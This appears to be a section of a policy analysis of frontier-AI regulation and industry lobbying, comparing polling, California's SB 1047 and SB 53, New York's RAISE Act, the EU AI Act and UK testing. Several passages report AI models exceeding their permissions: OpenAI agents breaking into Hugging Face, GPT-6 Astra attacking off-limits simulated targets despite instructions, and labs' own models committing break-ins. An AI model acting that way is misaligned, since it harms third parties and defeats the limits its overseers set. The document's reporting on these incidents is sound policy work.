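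More people supported blocking a release than testing, although blocking is the more drastic step. At least 8% of the sample must have favoured blocking dangerous models but not the tests that would find them. The wording probably explains this. The blocking question described a model that was already a threat, which made it hard to say no. The testing question mentioned a benefit, safety, but no cost. Fewer of the same voters would probably have agreed if a pollster had asked whether Washington should hold back American models for a month while Chinese ones went on sale. Sponsors can get a helpful result without falsifying anything because they choose which question to ask.

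Poll results on technology companies can depend on whether the question names individual companies or the whole category. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, cites polling from November 2025 in which seven big technology companies had an average net favourability (the share of people with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one) of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. The figures appear in a report from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which argues that Democrats have been wrong to attack the companies, but a campaigner for stricter rules could cite the −2 from the same poll.

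General questions about AI draw more negative answers. CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% negative. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. Much of the 20-point gap may come from the exit poll's question, which left less room for people in the middle. In the first poll, 28% of voters chose neither side, and 64% of those who did choose (46 of 72) were negative.

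Some poll answers don't reliably predict how people will vote. Arab48 reports that about three-quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters polled by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI super PACs. Most candidates backed by Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, won anyway. Many were in safe seats, and few voters check who paid for an advertisement. HR NEWS adds that voters don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

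Polls are most useful when the question is simple and the gap between public opinion and policy is wide. People who want the government to test models before release might see the June order as a partial step, since it allows testing but doesn't require it. The order has no provision for blocking dangerous models, which 87% of Republican voters support. Even if the poll's wording raised that figure, the gap is wide.

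Capture would explain that gap, but so would other things. Large majorities of Americans have told pollsters for decades that they want term limits for members of Congress, and Congress hasn't adopted them, even without an industry lobbying against them. Politicians can ignore an opinion that doesn't decide votes. Trump also dislikes regulation, and his party was divided over AI. Showing capture would require evidence that officials were ready to give voters what they wanted until companies persuaded them not to. The drafting of the June order comes closest, but the evidence of company influence there is good only for the length of the review.

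Peltzman's model predicts that an industry will lose influence as voters pay more attention, and this may be happening. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending. But it is still easier for an industry to block a law than to get one passed, which requires winning over both houses and the president. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. A majority of 55 Democrats would need five Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

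## Oversight in California, New York, the EU and the UK

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. California, New York and the European Union have, and Britain tests the models without one. Much the same companies lobby all these governments, whose politics differ. The rules vary more than they would if the companies' wishes decided everything, but Democratic California's rules bear some resemblance to those of Trump's Washington, so party politics doesn't fully explain them either. This uneven pattern gives some idea of where industry influence works and where it fails.

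### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down and write a safety protocol that an outsider could check. The developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Auditors would check compliance every year, and a state Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the threshold.

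Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections.

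Newsom's first reason for the veto, the bill's narrow coverage, looks doubtful because a year later he signed a replacement with the same fault. Wiener's SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold and puts its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A governor could answer that a modest disclosure law misleads people less because they expect less from it. But the two bills differ mainly in what they require companies to do.

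After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group to provide the evidence he had asked for. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify", and Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around it. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. The law has no release ban, shutdown requirement, audit or board, and it provides little of the verification that the report recommended. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

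SB 53 also has lower penalties than SB 1047, capped at $1 million per violation. If a company spent $500 million on computing to train a model and then broke the rules in a way that hurt people, SB 1047 would have let the state seek up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, as well as damages.

SB 53 also has a weaker reporting duty than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted without a user's request and raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 gives them 15 days, and generally requires them to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 may not have required a report.

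OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, with OpenAI arguing that Congress should write such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company would have preferred a federal law but thought the technology would advance before one passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law grants a small part of this request by letting a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equivalent or stricter.

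The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists no AI lab among the bill's official supporters or opponents. The opponents were trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. A company can oppose a safety bill through an association without putting its own name on the letter.

Supporters praised a version of SB 53 that, according to their letter, let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have protected any employee or contractor. An engineer on another team who discovered a false safety report would have to rely on the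 state's ordinary whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrower eligibility to late amendments, and Winshell's earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), reported that industry lobbying weakened the bill.

That is decent evidence of corrosive capture, since companies objected to strict duties and those duties disappeared. But the governor's own experts had recommended starting with transparency, which could also explain the change. SB 1047's audit rules have since partly returned. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that they might come back under the next governor, but Newsom himself signed two laws in September that set standards for independent AI audits and create a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits,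 assessments*. The industry had kept lobbying in the meantime, but several labs had admitted to break-ins by their own models, which fits Peltzman's point about voters' attention.

### New York's bill, before and after the governor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), that version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Like SB 1047, it banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

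Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amended law uses the same $500 million revenue test as California's and has no release ban. The top penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and, unlike California, will have an office that can write further rules, housed in the Department of Financial Services, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

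The new threshold seems to have benefited start-ups and their investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are covered either way, because they earn far more than $500 million a year. The threshold relieves a start-up that has spent $200 million of its investors' money on training and has little revenue. Under entry-barrier capture, in which incumbents shape rules to keep out competitors, the opposite would be expected. The change suits venture capitalists, some of whom were funding Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor.

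The companies may not have asked for the changes. Published accounts attribute them to the governor, who wanted "a unified benchmark" with California, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. She may also have been passing on companies' complaints, or trying to make Trump less likely to target the law, since he had signed an order against state AI laws eight days earlier. Any of these motives would have produced the same amendment.

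Hochul has since moved the other way. When she announced the new office's first full-time employee in September 2026, she said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would have required roughly the same thing two years earlier. The RAISE Act's duties take effect on January 1, 2027.

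Illinois has gone further than California or New York by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as "reverse federalism", in which state laws add up to a national standard. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, so either it changed its mind about regulation or it found the newer rules acceptable.

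### The European Union's law and its code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of such models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The risks include weapons, hacking and loss of control, as in the American laws, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

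The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that other groups had far less access. The drafters did need to know what developers could actually do, and the Commission published each draft as the work progressed. When the third draft made it optional for developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested publicly. Outsiders could not protest changes to Executive Order 14409's framework in the same way, because it was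 unpublished.

Despite their access, the companies did not all accept the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it evidently objected to the chapters on transparency and copyright. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but have to show compliance some other way.

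Lobbying won a delay elsewhere in the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but kept the general-purpose rules on schedule. Officials had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European firms, while the frontier duties fall mostly on American ones.

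| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | As SB 53 | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations |
| Outside check | Annual audit | None required | None required | AI Office can test models itself |
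| Keeping a model off the market | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | None | None | AI Office can restrict access |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Top penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

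A company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion in the EU, over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The EU has not yet imposed such a fine. The Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate and fine AI model developers only since August 2, 2026, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people. The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests asked developers of leading models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries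 of their training data.

The office also has to consider how Washington will react. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Companies that fail to persuade Brussels may be able to get their own government to press their case.

### Britain: testing without a law

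Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. It favoured leaving other AI mostly to existing regulators. Ministers then delayed a bill to set these rules, reportedly in part to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and had not introduced it in Parliament by the end of 2025.

UK AISI is a research body inside a government department. It can't compel a company to hand over a model or stop a release. Its job is to test models, help developers fix the problems it finds and inform officials. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that the survey of two years' testing was not meant to recommend policy. UK AISI's formal position is therefore the same as CAISI's.

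UK AISI publishes what it finds about American models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release, was more likely than earlier models to attack simulated targets that were off limits, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

On December 1 UK AISI published results from its hardest hacking test, a practice network called Zero Energy that imitates a company doing secret commercial research. The network has separate zones for office staff, administrators and researchers. Unlike earlier tests, it had no planted route to the goal. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research zone. UK AISI had spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's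 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never passed. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With only 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that rate would be useful to an attacker.

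Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's weaknesses, which the institute's report includes. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work in the simulation. The most awkward flaw was a mistake in the router's settings that let the models reach internal systems they were supposed to break into first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's admission that the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise". The institute plans to fix this in the next version. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the test's conditions, so the newer models did improve, even if the result overstates their absolute ability.

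Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which would have been difficult if the report had been secret. OpenAI may not mind much if the British government says its model is very good at hacking, so the September findings are better evidence that the institute will publish results a developer dislikes. Together, the two sets of findings weaken the excuse that CAISI must stay silent about American models to keep its access to them, since the institute also depends on voluntary access and has so far kept it after publishing unwelcome results. The White House's directive to stop publishing is a better explanation for CAISI's silence.

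Britain's arrangement has limits. The US government has reportedly asked labs to let American testers examine models first. Publication also doesn't stop a launch, and both Astra models are on sale.

### Washington against the states

Trump's allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to pre-empt state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the ban. A second attempt, attached to another bill late in 2025, also failed.

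On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order relied mostly on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. By May 2026 the task force existed but the Commerce Department's list had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March 2026, a White House plan for Congress said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported.

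The tech industry welcomed the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Large companies have also lobbied Congress for a single federal standard, though Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban. The case for a single standard has some merit, since fifty sets of definitions would be a nuisance, especially for small companies. Opponents of preemption include state attorneys general, consumer groups and many Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants his state to require safety protocols, told a panel in December that even a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

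The 99–1 vote against Cruz's ban was a heavy defeat for a wealthy industry, but the ban covered more than frontier models. It would have threatened state laws on deepfakes, child safety and the imitation of singers' voices, which matters to Nashville's music industry. A ban on state frontier-model rules alone might have done much better.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change. California and New York still have their frontier AI laws.

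The leading bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which make up most of what the state frontier laws cover. On November 19, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Somebody would still have to decide which laws are stricter, which could be difficult if, for example, one law had a 72-hour deadline and a $1 million penalty and another had a 15-day deadline and a $10 million penalty.

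### What the comparison supports

Industry influence has not prevented regulation. Most large developers opposed SB 1047, but two years later three states and the EU had binding laws on frontier models. The influence is clearer in what the American laws leave out. SB 1047 and the legislature's version of the RAISE Act would both have banned dangerous releases and imposed much larger penalties than the enacted laws do, but those provisions never took effect.

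They lost them when a governor was deciding whether to sign. Similarly, in Washington in May 2026, Sacks's call to the president stopped the signing of the federal order. The companies did worst in the Senate vote, where they needed dozens of people to agree, perhaps because one official is easier to persuade than a whole chamber. SB 53 is a counterexample, because the legislature passed the late amendments that weakened it.

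Local economic interest may matter as much as lobbying. California has the most AI companies to lose, and its governor vetoed the strictest American bill. The EU has few frontier developers and adopted the largest fines. The UK, home of Google DeepMind, has no frontier AI law. New York fits this pattern less well, since few of the leading developers are based there and its governor still softened the state's bill.

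Half a dozen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the cases aren't independent. New York's governor deliberately copied California, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the "Sacramento Effect", and the Illinois law closely follows both. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had shifted from liability to transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047. If companies influenced that fight and the other states copied the outcome, the three weak penalty clauses reflect a single lobbying success.

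Governments may also be copying the companies. SB 53 notes that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and its supporters argued that its demands were minimal compared with what those companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks. Lawmakers may have recognized a sensible industry practice and made it compulsory for laggards, or they may have required only what the industry was willing to do. Illinois passed its audit requirement at about the time OpenAI was proposing annual audits. A better test of governments' independence would be whether one enforces a duty that every leading lab opposes. The EU has the power to do so, but its evaluators have been at work for only four months.
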